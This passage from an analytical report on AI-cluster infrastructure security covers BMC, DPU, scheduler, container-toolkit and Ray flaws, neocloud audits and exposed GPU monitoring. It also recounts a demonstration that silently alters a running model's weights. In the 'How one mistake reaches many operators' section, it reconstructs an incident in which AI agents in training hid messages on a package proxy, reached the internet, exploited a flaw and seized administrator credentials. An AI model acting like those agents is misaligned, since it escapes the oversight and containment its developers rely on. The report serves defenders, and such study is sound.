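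The number of machines behind company firewalls is probably far larger. SecurityWeek reports that AMI's BMC products are in millions of devices from makers including Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Gigabyte and Nvidia. Eclypsium confirmed this flaw on products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. Each manufacturer had to add AMI's fix to its own firmware before operators could install it, and operators had to take servers offline to do so.

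In March, Eclypsium knew of no attacks using the flaw. On June 25, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation (CISA (2025)). It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog. Federal agencies had until July 16 to fix it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. CISA did not name the attackers or the victims, so the listing does not establish whether anyone used the flaw against an AI cluster.

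### The 2026 findings

Moore's study suggests that the AMI flaw was not unusual. Moore confirmed 123 flaws in products from 31 vendors, nine of them critical and 14 high in severity. An attacker needs a valid login to exploit most of them, but in three vendors' products Moore could chain flaws to gain administrator rights without one.

| Devices scanned | Open without a password, from flaws already known | Open without a password, with the new flaws |
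|---|---|---|
| 125,430 on the public internet | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| 130,448 on internal company networks | 8.3% | 29.2% |

These devices come from many kinds of organizations, and the internet figures include decoys that security teams run to attract attackers, so the rates don't carry over directly to GPU clusters. Comparing the rows still shows that BMCs behind a firewall had weaker security than those facing the internet, perhaps because attackers have already forced the owners of exposed machines to fix or remove them. An operator that relies on its firewall alone may have a lot of weak equipment behind it.

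Some of the weakness comes from the design of IPMI, the older management protocol, rather than from programming errors. IPMI requires the BMC to send a value calculated from the user's password before the user has logged in. Anyone who receives this value can test password guesses offline without triggering a lockout. Researchers reported this in 2013, but no patch can fix it because the standard requires it. In Moore's scan of internal networks, 47% of devices returned such a value.

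Avoiding AMI's firmware would not have protected operators from the new flaws. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists OpenBMC, Dell, HPE and Supermicro products as affected, as well as AMI's, and TechSpot adds Nvidia's own OpenBMC-based systems. Moore also used language models to unpack and test firmware from 40 vendors, using 38 billion tokens (the units in which models process text) in one month. Most of the leads were wrong, but attackers can now afford the same kind of search.

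Operators rely on a signature check to keep malicious firmware off a BMC, but Supermicro acknowledged in its *Vulnerability Disclosure* that a specially built image could bypass that check on some of its boards. Binarly, which sells tools for detecting such flaws, had reported the problem, and in January 2026 it announced two more flaws that let attackers install malicious Supermicro firmware. It warned that this firmware could survive the standard process of preparing a server for its next user.

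### Host-trusted and zero-trust DPUs

A setting on Nvidia's BlueField DPUs determines whether an intruder who takes over the server can tamper with security rules on the card. Nvidia promotes the cards as a good place to enforce tenant isolation on the ground that an intruder cannot do this.

BlueField DPUs run in "host-trusted" mode by default, which lets an administrator on the server reach the DPU's processors over an internal link, restart them and install a new operating system on the card. This is convenient for a company that owns both the server and the card. Zero-trust mode closes the link, and the card appears to the server as an ordinary network card.

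On bare metal, the customer is the server's administrator, so Nvidia's default trusts the same person the operator is trying to contain, as Nanos and colleagues point out. A tenant that takes over the DPU can interfere with the rules that separate its traffic from everyone else's. It can also leave altered software on the DPU, which wiping the server's disks doesn't remove. Nanos and colleagues checked only a few machines and found the link open on at least one provider's.

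Bare-metal rental can also make a published flaw more serious. CVE-2025-23299 affects a management interface in BlueField and some other Nvidia network cards, and may let a highly privileged user on the server run arbitrary code. Most companies would already trust anyone with such privileges, but a bare-metal provider gives them to every customer.

Zero-trust mode, which protects the DPU from the server, does not protect the server from an attacker on the DPU. Nvidia's threat detection software, DOCA Argus, runs on the DPU and reads the server's memory to look for intruders, and an attacker on the DPU may be able to use the same kind of access. At the CanSecWest conference in 2026, Lyakhov and Michael showed in *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit* how to bypass Secure Boot on a BlueField-3 and install malicious code that runs before the DPU's operating system. From there, they attacked the host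 server's memory.

The main defense against this is again the IOMMU. It is off by default in many servers' startup settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

### Changing a running model's answers

Lyakhov and Michael work at Eclypsium, which showed in October 2026 what such access could do to an AI model. CNN reported the demonstration in a story carried by Scripps News.

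The researchers used an Nvidia computing platform. The attack starts from a network with access to the server's DPU or BMC and requires certain security settings to be off. An attacker with access to the DPU can read and change code and data in the server's memory, including the weights of a model that is answering questions. The attack takes less than a minute, and the model's users see no sign of it.

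In one test, the altered model gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, its answer to a user with chest pain was to stay at home instead of going to the hospital. Errors about a single subject are harder to notice than the general collapse in accuracy that GPUHammer caused.

Nvidia replied that it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know. It also said that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. Two outside experts found the work credible. One of them, the hardware security instructor Joe FitzPatrick, called the attacks fundamentally the same as any others that use direct memory access.

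The method is old, but the demonstration adds evidence that an attacker can use it to steer a model's answers on chosen subjects. CNN's report gives two striking examples but no success rate or model name. Eclypsium also has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* advertises a product for checking hardware before installation and between training runs.

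Confidential computing would probably stop this attack where it is available, because it keeps the DPU and the BMC outside the protected area. An operator could also periodically compare the weights in memory with the original file, since a finished model's weights shouldn't change. An attacker who controls the server's memory might also tamper with the checking program, so another machine would have to do part of the check.

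The experiment did not involve training, where the weights change at every step. If several groups of accelerators hold copies of the model, those copies should match after each update, and the training software could catch an altered copy by comparing them. Many large runs save memory by keeping only one copy of each piece of the training state, so the software would have no second copy to compare it with.

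### Settings that restore the boundaries

Most of these attacks depend on a setting that makes sense when one organization owns everything but is dangerous when a customer has administrator rights.

| Boundary | Common starting point | Safer setting |
|---|---|---|
| One tenant's servers to another's | All servers in the default InfiniBand partition | Private partitions, with M_Key and SA_Key set |
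| Server to its BMC | Internal channel open, no password required | Channel disabled |
| Network to BMC | IPMI on, many BMCs on one network | IPMI off, each BMC on its own VLAN |
| Server to its DPU | Host-trusted mode | Zero-trust mode |
| DPU or BMC to server memory | IOMMU off | IOMMU on |

An operator that serves many tenants needs the same settings at every site, so common practice helps it more than hardening a single site. Manufacturers could do even more by making the safer settings the default, which would also protect the customers of careless operators. Concentrating sensitive work at one site that the developer runs itself reduces the risk from attacks that start with administrator rights on a server, because nobody else has those rights.

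The management network needs the most care. Moore recommends turning off IPMI and managing BMCs only through Redfish, its modern replacement. This removes most of the weaknesses he found, but CVE-2024-54085 was a flaw in Redfish. With either protocol, operators should assume that someone will find another way past the login, and they should limit who can reach the login page.

Putting all BMCs on a single separate network is not enough to contain an intrusion. Eclypsium warns that an intruder who controls one BMC could send commands to every other BMC on the same network and keep all the servers restarting indefinitely. Giving each BMC its own VLAN would contain the damage. The BMC should also have its own network port. Some servers let it share the main port, which leaves it protected only by the firewall rules written for the server. On several makers' servers, a BMC administrator can switch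 to the shared port with one command, so the operator has to keep checking which port is in use.

Between tenants, the operator should reinstall and then verify the firmware on the BMC, the DPU and the server's other components. The verification can't rely on the version number that the device reports, as iLOBleed shows. A hardware root of trust can check the firmware's signature independently, although Supermicro's flaws show that this check also needs updates. For the most sensitive work, the operator could read the flash chip directly and compare its contents with a known good copy.

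Reinstalling and verifying firmware takes time at the scale of a frontier cluster. At eight GPUs per server, the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 would fill about 27,500 servers. If Anthropic and SpaceX ended their agreement on 90 days' notice and used the whole period for the handover, someone would have to process more than 300 servers a day.

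## Flaws in schedulers, orchestration and shared AI software

Slurm, Kubernetes and Ray all run users' programs across a cluster, but they differ in how they control who can submit work. Slurm relies on a secret key stored on every machine. Kubernetes checks requests against rules that the operator has to write. For a long time, Ray accepted work from anyone who could reach it over the network.

### Slurm and its shared key

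Slurm must verify a researcher's identity before hundreds of servers run programs in her name. Most Slurm clusters use a small program called MUNGE for this. On her login server, MUNGE attaches her user number to the job request and seals it with a secret key. On the receiving machine, MUNGE checks the seal with the same key. According to the *Authentication Plugins* guide from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, the key has to be on the controller, the accounting server, every computing server and every machine users submit jobs from.

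A Slurm cluster uses one shared key to both create and check user credentials, so anyone who copies the key from a single machine can pose as any user on every machine in the cluster. A cluster with 4,000 accelerators in eight-GPU servers holds at least 500 copies. If each server had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking its copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Ordinary users can't read the key file, but bare-metal tenants can because they have administrator rights. An operator should therefore never put two bare-metal tenants in the same Slurm cluster.

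In February 2026, Dunlap, who maintains MUNGE, announced a memory error in the software that let any local user extract key material from the running program (Dunlap, 2026, *CVE-2026-25506*). It affected every version from 0.5 to 0.5.17. A researcher had found the flaw during a security audit, and Dunlap knew of no attacks that used it. Tim Wickberg, who directs Slurm's development, told operators to treat it like a flaw that gives a local user full administrator rights.

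The two maintainers gave different advice about replacing the key. Installing the fix stops further leaks, but a key that someone has already copied still works. Dunlap advised sites to schedule maintenance and generate new keys. Wickberg recommended against this for sites that installed the fix promptly, because a MUNGE key cannot be replaced safely while the cluster is running. For a cluster with many users, Dunlap's advice seems better, since the flaw had been present for many versions and a careful thief would leave little trace. A training job can save a checkpoint and stop, so it should lose only hours of computing when the key is replaced, not the whole run.

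The flaw did not affect Slurm's own replacement for MUNGE, available since version 23.11. Like MUNGE, the replacement needs a shared key on every machine. Since version 24.05, however, it has accepted several keys with expiry dates, so an operator can change keys without restarting the whole cluster at once, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

Flaws in Slurm have also repeatedly let ordinary users and junior administrators gain privileges they were not granted. CVE-2025-43904 let a coordinator, who manages accounts for one group, promote a user to full administrator. Sixteen months after that flaw was fixed, *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9 are now available* (Wickberg, 2026) announced fixes for eight more CVEs. One of these flaws again let someone with a limited role alter administrators' accounts. Another let users write files where they had no permission to, according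 to Debian's *CVE-2026-65107*.

### Kubernetes and its optional checks

A request to start a program on Kubernetes goes to the control plane, the central programs that manage the cluster and record what should be running on it. The control plane checks who sent the request and what the sender's role permits. An admission policy can then reject a dangerous request, such as one for a container with access to the host server's files. If the request passes, an agent called the kubelet starts the container on a server. Network policies determine which other containers the new container can contact.

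| Check | What it should prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane | One tenant seeing or managing another's programs | Several tenants use the same control plane |
| Kubelet | Outsiders sending commands straight to a server | The agent is reachable from the internet |
| Network policy | One tenant's containers contacting another's | No rule blocks traffic by default |
| Admission policy | Containers with access to the host server | The operator never added a policy |

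A cluster can run normally with some of these checks missing. For example, Kubernetes lets every container contact every other one until someone adds a rule against it.

Nanos and colleagues found the first three failures together at one neocloud. It used vCluster, which gives each tenant a virtual Kubernetes cluster, and put several tenants on the same servers, although vCluster's documentation advises against this. When logged in to their own account, the testers could see the names other tenants had given to parts of their systems. Every server's kubelet had a public internet address, and the installed software was more than two years out of date.

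The testers identified three possible routes into other tenants' systems. They built one in an afternoon and used it to run code in a second tenant account that they controlled. The provider took a few months to fix the problems, mostly by upgrading vCluster and following its instructions.

One neighbor on those servers sold access to AI models. An attacker could have read its customers' prompts and perhaps changed the answers. If a customer's coding agent ran whatever commands the model returned, a changed answer could also have given the attacker control of that customer's computer.

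When AI agents from OpenAI broke into several of Hugging Face's clusters in July 2026, the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, had no admission policy to reject containers with access to the host.

Most of these failures come from bad settings, which one common configuration could fix. Old software is harder to fix this way, because a common configuration also goes out of date.

### Ray and the dispute over CVE-2023-48022

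Ray distributes Python programs across many machines and is designed to run whatever code its users send. Ray's security guide warns that anyone who can reach its dashboard, job interface or client service can run code on the cluster. Ray also doesn't isolate jobs from each other. The guide therefore calls for a tightly controlled network, trusted code, and a separate cluster for any work that needs isolation.

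CVE-2023-48022 concerns the job interface, which accepted jobs without a login. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is marked "Disputed".

Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, responded to researchers' reports of five flaws in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed four by then, but did not consider the fifth, the missing login, "a vulnerability, or even a bug". Anyscale argued that a security flaw gives someone a power they should not have, whereas anyone who can reach Ray's dashboard is meant to be able to run code. An outsider would first have to get past the surrounding network. Anyscale also worried that a login would lead operators to rely on Ray's own protection and neglect network security. It still agreed that a login could be useful as an extra layer and promised to add one.

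Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), of the security company Oligo, object in *ShadowRay 2.0* that many users deploy Ray without heeding the warning, and that attackers have repeatedly taken over the resulting clusters. They add that, because of the dispute, no version counts as the fix, so defenders can't solve the problem by upgrading.

The security firm Bishop Fox objected that an administrator who turned on Ray's encryption still couldn't give users different permissions, such as read-only access to the dashboard, according to SC Media's *New critical Ray AI framework vulnerability emerges*. Even on a private network, one stolen employee account with network access would then be enough to control the whole Ray cluster.

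In November 2025, the company VulnCheck issued a second CVE because Ray's new login was off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* records that the CVE program rejected it within a week, on the grounds that it did not describe a valid flaw under Anyscale's own security model and conflicted with the 2023 entry. The disputed 2023 entry remains in the catalog, so the program has in effect accepted Anyscale's definition for only one of the two entries.

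Another flaw in Ray exposed a weakness in the trusted-network argument. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page could run commands through Ray on a developer's laptop if the developer opened the page in Firefox or Safari. The attacker did not need to join the network, because the developer's browser was already inside it and loaded the page from outside. Saglam, who works at Anyscale, writes that a login token would have stopped this kind of attack.

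Anyscale described Ray's security guarantees accurately, and an operator who followed its guidance closely would have blocked most outside attackers. But open job submission was a poor default for software that thousands of teams install, many of them without a security specialist. Anyscale has since changed the default, which comes close to accepting this.

Ray 2.52, released in November 2025, added optional token authentication, which requires users and servers to present a secret token. Saglam wrote in August 2026 that it was still optional. According to Ray's token documentation, version 2.59 turns authentication on by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. If an operator starts a cluster's main server without a token, version 2.59 gives a warning, while version 2.61 refuses to start the server unless the operator has deliberately disabled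 authentication.

The token is only a partial fix because every user and server in a cluster holds the same one, it never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. It resembles Slurm's key, except that MUNGE identifies the individual user. On Kubernetes, an operator can instead control access to Ray through each user's Kubernetes permissions, and can then withdraw one person's access. Neither method isolates jobs within a Ray cluster.

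### The Nvidia Container Toolkit

A container can't normally use the host's GPUs. The Nvidia Container Toolkit connects them as the container starts, using administrator rights on the host. The toolkit has to handle files and settings from the container image, which may come from a tenant or an unknown author. The failure occurred at the boundary between that image and the toolkit's privileged program.

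| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Nvidia releases a fix for CVE-2024-0132, rated 9.0 out of 10 |
| By February 2025 | The fix proves incomplete, and version 1.17.4 closes the gap (CVE-2025-23359) |
| May 17, 2025 | Nvidia receives a report of CVE-2025-23266, also rated 9.0 |
| July 15, 2025 | Nvidia publishes a bulletin on CVE-2025-23266, which version 1.17.8 fixes |
| July 1, 2026 | Nvidia publishes CVE-2026-24260, which version 1.19.1 fixes |

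The cloud security company Wiz found the first flaw. The toolkit checked a file's location before using it, and a malicious container image could change the location in between. This gave the attacker access to the host's files, which they could use to take control of the whole server. Wiz found exploitable installations at several cloud providers, and at some of them it could have taken over a Kubernetes cluster shared by several tenants. The flaw also affected Google's gVisor, which isolates containers more strongly than usual.

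Nvidia's security team realized that its first fix for CVE-2024-0132 could still be bypassed. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* describes the same gap, and Yupeng (2025) reported it independently in *CVE-2025-23359*. For about five months, even operators who installed the official fix promptly could still be vulnerable. Even version 1.17.4 is safe only if the operator leaves one compatibility feature off, as it is by default.

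CVE-2025-23266, described in Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, crossed the same boundary in a simpler way. The privileged program accepted settings from the container image, and those settings could make it run the attacker's code on the host. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, the 2026 flaw is another gap between checking something and using it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates its severity at 8.5.

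Four CVEs at one boundary in under two years suggest that another will follow. Installing each fix is necessary, but running the container inside a virtual machine limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. Nanos and colleagues used the 2025 flaw to escape a container on several providers' machines and gained control only of the surrounding virtual machine. They didn't try to escape the virtual machine, so the test doesn't show how strong that barrier was.

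A firewall offers little protection because the attack arrives inside images that people choose to run, including those that a frontier developer's own staff download to bare-metal servers.

### How one mistake reaches many operators

Programmers often copy code between AI projects. In November 2025, Oligo used the name ShadowMQ for a flaw that had spread this way through inference software, the programs that run trained models. The affected programs received messages over the network and unpacked them with pickle, a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data it unpacks, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server. A safe design checks who sent each message and uses a format that can carry only data.

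Meta had fixed the error in its Llama Stack in 2024, but Oligo found the same pattern in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. One of the affected files was labelled as adapted from vLLM. Copying makes repairs harder, because a fix to the original doesn't reach the copies. A tool that lists a server's installed packages won't reveal the copied code.

A program can download another package as a dependency instead of copying its code. Fixes to that package then reach everyone who updates, but so do malicious changes. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to Python's public package index. PyTorch, the most common framework for training models, used a package of the same name from its own index for its experimental nightly builds. Python's standard installer gave priority to the public package, so anyone who used it to install a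 nightly build on Linux between December 25 and 30 could have received the malicious version, which collected files from the user's home directory, including login keys. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. The PyTorch team renamed its package and registered the old name so nobody else could use it.

The failure occurred at the boundary between PyTorch's trusted package index and a public one where anyone can upload. Many companies now put a package proxy between the two, which downloads packages for machines without internet access. In 2026, such a proxy, a product called Artifactory, was the weak point in an incident at OpenAI that Nanos and colleagues reconstruct. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was training.

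On May 8, an agent without internet access found that it could write files to the proxy as well as read packages from it. Other agents later found its file and began leaving each other messages there. They reached the internet through the proxy on May 26. By June 26, they had found a flaw, now CVE-2026-65617, that let them run code on the proxy, and they then obtained administrator credentials. OpenAI discovered all this on July 4, after the agents' heavy use had overloaded the proxy. It fixed the flaws it knew about, but by July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again, and they then found another way to run code.

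Nanos and colleagues do not report that the agents altered any packages, but with control of the proxy, the agents might have been able to replace software for every machine that installed from it, including machines with access to model weights. A package proxy should be read-only for the machines that use it. Installers should also check each package against a fingerprint recorded in advance, so that altered copies fail. For the most sensitive training runs, a developer can use a separate proxy that no experimental agent can reach.

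AI clusters also depend on a small number of suppliers. In December 2025, Nvidia bought SchedMD, the developer of Slurm, which Nvidia reports is used by more than half of the world's top 100 supercomputers. Nvidia already supplied accelerators, InfiniBand equipment, DPUs and the Container Toolkit. This concentration would help safer defaults spread, but an attacker who corrupted Nvidia's software releases could also reach most operators. Hardening a single site would help against such an attack only if that site checked or delayed its updates.

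### How long fixes take

Operators with the same software can get the same fix at very different times. On April 23, 2025, Slurm's developers told paying customers about CVE-2025-43904 and offered them a patch, two weeks before the public release (Wickberg, 2025). Ubuntu did not publish corrected packages until May 2026. That update, *USN-8236-1*, also fixed a Slurm flaw with a CVE number from 2023.

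An operator that built Slurm from the developer's code could have been safe in May 2025, while one that relied on Ubuntu's packages could have installed every available update and stayed vulnerable for another year. Protection also arrived unevenly for the eight flaws of September 2026. Paying customers again had two weeks' notice, and Debian corrected its newer release but still listed the older one as vulnerable to the file-writing flaw.

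Attackers may still exploit a flaw after a fix is available. The flaw that let web pages send commands to Ray was fixed on November 26, 2025. CISA added it to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities almost nine months later, on August 17, 2026, and gave federal agencies three days to act. Operators that had kept Ray up to date already had the fix.

"Install all updates" is therefore too vague to serve as a common rule for operators. A useful rule would set a deadline that starts when the original developer releases an update, and would require operators to know which of their packages lag behind.

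### Whether AI has increased the number of known flaws

AI systems can now find serious software flaws and write working attacks, as the agents at OpenAI did. Nanos and colleagues expected this to cause a sharp rise in published CVEs, but they found no clear change in the quarterly counts for Nvidia's GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker. Linux kernel CVEs were on course for a monthly record in August 2026, but the June count was about average and the overall change was not statistically significant.

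Nanos and colleagues found two exceptions. Members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program that uses AI to find flaws in common software, published significantly more CVEs than comparable organizations after the program began. CVEs in Nvidia's and AMD's AI software also rose. The researchers are cautious about both results. Glasswing members have a reason to advertise how much they are fixing, and AI software is changing quickly and attracting more users, which would produce more reports anyway. Programmers using AI may also be introducing new bugs. The team's many other tests showed nothing, so one or two positive results could be luck.

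The lack of a general rise is weak evidence that little has changed. If a product has ten CVEs in an average quarter, chance alone will often produce anything from 4 to 17, so a true increase of 50% could easily go unnoticed for a while. Real counts are even more erratic because developers publish flaws in batches, as Slurm did with eight at once. Google's Chrome team, which uses AI to automate much of its work finding and fixing flaws, reports a steep rise in fixes, including one for a 13-year-old flaw. Other projects may be finding more flaws than their human reviewers can process. Nanos and colleagues looked for signs that developers were skipping the CVE process and found none, but delays could still hide a rise.

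### What a count of flaws measures

A CVE count depends on how hard people look for flaws and how they report them. A product with many entries may be unusually insecure, or it may have good researchers examining it and an honest developer. Counting by publication date can also put a flaw in the wrong year. The affected software's developer fixed CVE-2025-43904 in May 2025, but GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, dates the catalog record to January 2026.

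Many of the most dangerous weaknesses don't appear in CVE counts. A Kubernetes cluster with no network policy, for example, has no CVE because the software is working as intended. Ray's open job interface has one disputed CVE, regardless of how many clusters it exposes. ShadowMQ was a single repeated mistake but led to several CVEs.

Severity scores have a similar problem because they don't account for how a particular operator uses the software. The MUNGE flaw's score was held to 7.7 partly because an attacker needs a local account. But on a Slurm cluster, hundreds of users may have one, and a key stolen through the flaw works on every server. CVE-2025-23266 scored 9.0, but it poses little danger to a developer that runs only its own carefully checked images on its own servers.

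CVE records are more useful for finding patterns and checking versions than for estimating risk. They show that the same boundary in the Container Toolkit keeps failing and that Slurm has had repeated problems with administrative roles. An operator can also compare its installed versions with the published list of affected ones. Estimating risk requires knowing how many operators still run the affected versions, how they have configured them, and whether an attacker can reach them.

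## Audits and internet scans of GPU operators

Researchers have tried to find out how many operators run vulnerable software or leave dangerous settings in place, either by renting or borrowing clusters and testing them from the inside, or by scanning the internet for machines that accept requests from anyone. An inside test reveals a lot about an operator that agreed to take part. Scans also cover operators that haven't agreed, but only the parts of their systems that face the internet.

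### Testing from a customer's account

Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers for ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating system for companies that rent out GPUs. They logged in as a customer would, compared the installed software with the oldest versions considered safe, and checked what they could see of other tenants. They also ran performance tests, simulated hardware failures, and interviewed providers and their customers about design choices that a tenant can't see.

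The team looked only for publicly known weaknesses, some more than three years old. It wrote most of its test exploits by hand or with help from freely available AI models, because the strongest commercial models often refused. An attacker with a rented account and moderate skill could probably have done much the same.

The team told each provider how to reproduce and fix its faults, and set a 90-day deadline before publication. When a provider was slow, silent or hostile, the team informed that provider's investors and its current and prospective customers. No deadline expired. The team verified some of the fixes itself and relied on the provider's written confirmation for others.

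### What the testers found

One provider gave the testers a monitoring dashboard for their four servers, but it also showed a machine belonging to someone else. After reporting this, the testers found that the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every tenant's records, and separated tenants only in what it displayed. The key let them retrieve logs and measurements from banks, telecom companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

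The records included how busy each GPU was, the names of Slurm projects, how much storage each folder used, and how many requests AI models were receiving. They would help a thief decide whom to attack and when, though they would not give the thief any model weights. The provider fixed the fault within a week. A safer design gives each tenant's dashboard a key that works only for that tenant's data, so that a mistake in the display doesn't expose other tenants' data.

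At another provider, a query on the InfiniBand fabric returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, some belonging to other customers, because the default partition was still active. The testers stopped there and told the provider what to change. On a third provider's fabric, they could see 80 machines, although the network test between their own four servers failed. That provider also confirmed that one of its login keys gave administrator access to every server in the cluster, so anyone who stole the key could have had the same access.

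The 532-endpoint case may be older than the rest. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report the same misconfigured keys at the Vietnamese provider FPT, which they tested in November 2025 (*FPT CLOUD*), and at Ori, which they tested that autumn (*Radiant/Ori*). If the unnamed provider is FPT or Ori, the best-known number from the 2026 report comes from the previous round.

Outdated software was common and turned up even at large companies. The container escape through CVE-2025-23266 still worked at multiple providers at least nine months after Nvidia fixed it. In one comparison, an unnamed low-rated provider failed all four version checks. Microsoft's Azure passed those four, but its GPU driver was too old in the Slurm and Kubernetes environments the team tested. Only a handful of providers automatically track security bulletins, and most of the others update on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

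The testers found an open path to a DPU at one or more providers. They also found management networks open to tenants and storage systems that didn't enforce their own permissions.

The most serious result was the chain of faults at the provider that misused vCluster, which let the testers run code in a second tenant account that they also owned. A routine review could easily have rated each fault as minor, so Nanos and colleagues judge a design by whether one mistake is enough to expose another tenant. Several of the designs they tested failed that standard.

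Nearly all of these faults were bad settings or missed updates, which common security practices can fix. The faults in the shared control plane and the monitoring system are harder to fix properly because doing so may require rebuilding part of the service.

### A sample of volunteers

Nanos and colleagues refer to "most" neoclouds in their title, but they don't say how many providers had each fault. The closest figure is from the 2025 round, when SemiAnalysis made the container escape work at more than a dozen providers. According to CoreWeave, that round covered 84 providers, so at least 15% were vulnerable. The true share may be higher, because the testers may not have tried the escape at all 84.

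A sample of 25 providers gives only a rough estimate of how common a fault is. If exactly one of the 25 providers in 2026 had a monitoring key for all tenants, the usual 95% confidence range for the true rate would run from 0.1% to 20%, even assuming the 25 were a random sample. If a developer picked seven operators at random from the same market, the chance that at least one had the fault would be somewhere between under 1% and about 80%.

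The sample wasn't random either, because the providers chose to supply the clusters. SemiAnalysis tracks 323 providers (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026, *ClusterMAX 3.0*), so these 25 are about 8% of them. A provider that expects to do badly can decline, which would make the results look too good. But a provider can also do worse than usual on a test cluster. The provider with 80 visible machines said it had not finished setting up the cluster and had left out a security key in its rush to hand over the machines.

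Some of the operators that matter most to frontier developers may have no spare GPUs to lend for testing. *ClusterMAX 3.0* moves Fluidstack, Anthropic's data center partner, to "Unavailable", a category for services that SemiAnalysis can't yet verify, for example because they are sold out.

SemiAnalysis named FPT and Ori but left most of the other faulty providers unnamed, including the one with the vCluster chain. This protects their customers while repairs are under way, but it limits the practical use of the results because a developer can't tell which operators to avoid or which site to harden first.

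The testers and the companies they rate have commercial interests in the results. SemiAnalysis sells research to investors and GPU buyers. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) state in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that none of the firm's pay from clients depends on the ratings. CoreWeave advertises its top rating in press releases. In June 2026, vCluster (2026) promoted its product under the headline "ClusterMAX Named vCluster as a Security Requirement". Less than three months later, Nanos and colleagues described a provider that had installed it unsafely. The faults were real, since the providers fixed them. The commercial interests are more likely to affect which examples the public hears about and how alarming they sound.

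### Replies and later reviews

Some providers fixed the problems promptly. One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about visible endpoints, saying that it could damage the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the month of the test.

After the August report, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that rogue AI agents might take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* reported his warning alongside security statements from two large neoclouds. CoreWeave pointed to its access controls, encryption and container security, and Nebius pointed to new controls and a partnership with the security company CrowdStrike. Both companies described their products without responding to any particular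 finding.

SemiAnalysis published the full *ClusterMAX 3.0* on September 23, 2026. It reviewed 77 providers and gave medals to only 19. Because the rating combines security with nine other categories, such as price and reliability, the other 58 aren't necessarily insecure. SemiAnalysis explains that it rates providers relative to their peers, so a medal doesn't certify any fixed level of protection.

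Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, offered some independent support as a buyer in November 2026, when he said he had found only one neocloud with strong enough tenant isolation to consider for his customers' work. According to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*, he had talked to leading neoclouds that lacked a basic understanding of isolation or physical security. He didn't name them or say how many he had considered. Still, Databricks wants to rent computing power and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

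### Monitoring pages open to the internet

Nvidia's DCGM Exporter reads each GPU's temperature, workload, memory use and errors, and publishes them on a web page for the operator's monitoring system to collect. In four scans between March and May 2026, the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that showed this page to anyone on the internet, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*. None required a password or encrypted the data. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organizations, and their pages listed more than 12,000 GPUs, ranging from Nvidia's newest data center chips to gaming cards.

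This count is fairly reliable because every server returned real measurements. Each page also includes a unique ID for every GPU, so a researcher can avoid counting a GPU twice when its server's address changes.

Lava valued the hardware at about $100 million, or roughly $8,000 per GPU. The best data center chips cost far more, so cheaper cards probably made up much of the total. The 12,000 GPUs equal about 5% of the number at Colossus 1, a frontier cluster.

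About a quarter of the servers also exposed diagnostic pages that programmers use to find out why software is slow. Some of these pages keep a request open for as long as the sender chooses. Enough requests at once can exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it, which stops the operator from seeing GPU faults and may slow other programs on the server.

Lava's researchers found that Nvidia's official container had these diagnostic pages on by default. They had first assumed that careless operators had turned them on. Nvidia published the flaw as CVE-2026-47483 on July 28, with a severity of 8.2 out of 10, and fixed it in version 4.8.2. Current versions leave the pages off by default.

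The high score reflects the risk of a crash, and the flaw offers no direct way to steal weights. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) rates the possible loss of private information as low. It also shows that the attacker can't alter data and that no exploitation was known on the day of publication.

Node Exporter, a more general monitoring tool, may have given attackers more useful information. Lava found 12,096 public servers where Node Exporter reported on InfiniBand or similar network cards. One page was enough to identify the server's model, its operating system, its firmware versions and an active 400-gigabit port. An attacker can match exact versions like these to lists of known flaws without first breaking in.

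Lava's scans found thousands of operators' and customers' servers that evidently did not restrict network access. This also casts doubt on a common reason for playing down flaws in GPU monitoring tools. AMD disclosed that the Debian version of its own tool could let an outsider change a GPU's configuration, but it considered the practical risk much lower than the flaw first suggested because modern data centers typically restrict network access. The scans covered Nvidia's tool, not AMD's.

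### Who was responsible at Voltage Park

The largest group of exposed servers belonged to the neocloud Voltage Park, with 71 running DCGM Exporter and 672 running Node Exporter. The company confirmed that its customers had installed all the exposed copies of DCGM Exporter and most of those of Node Exporter. Its security team then contacted those customers.

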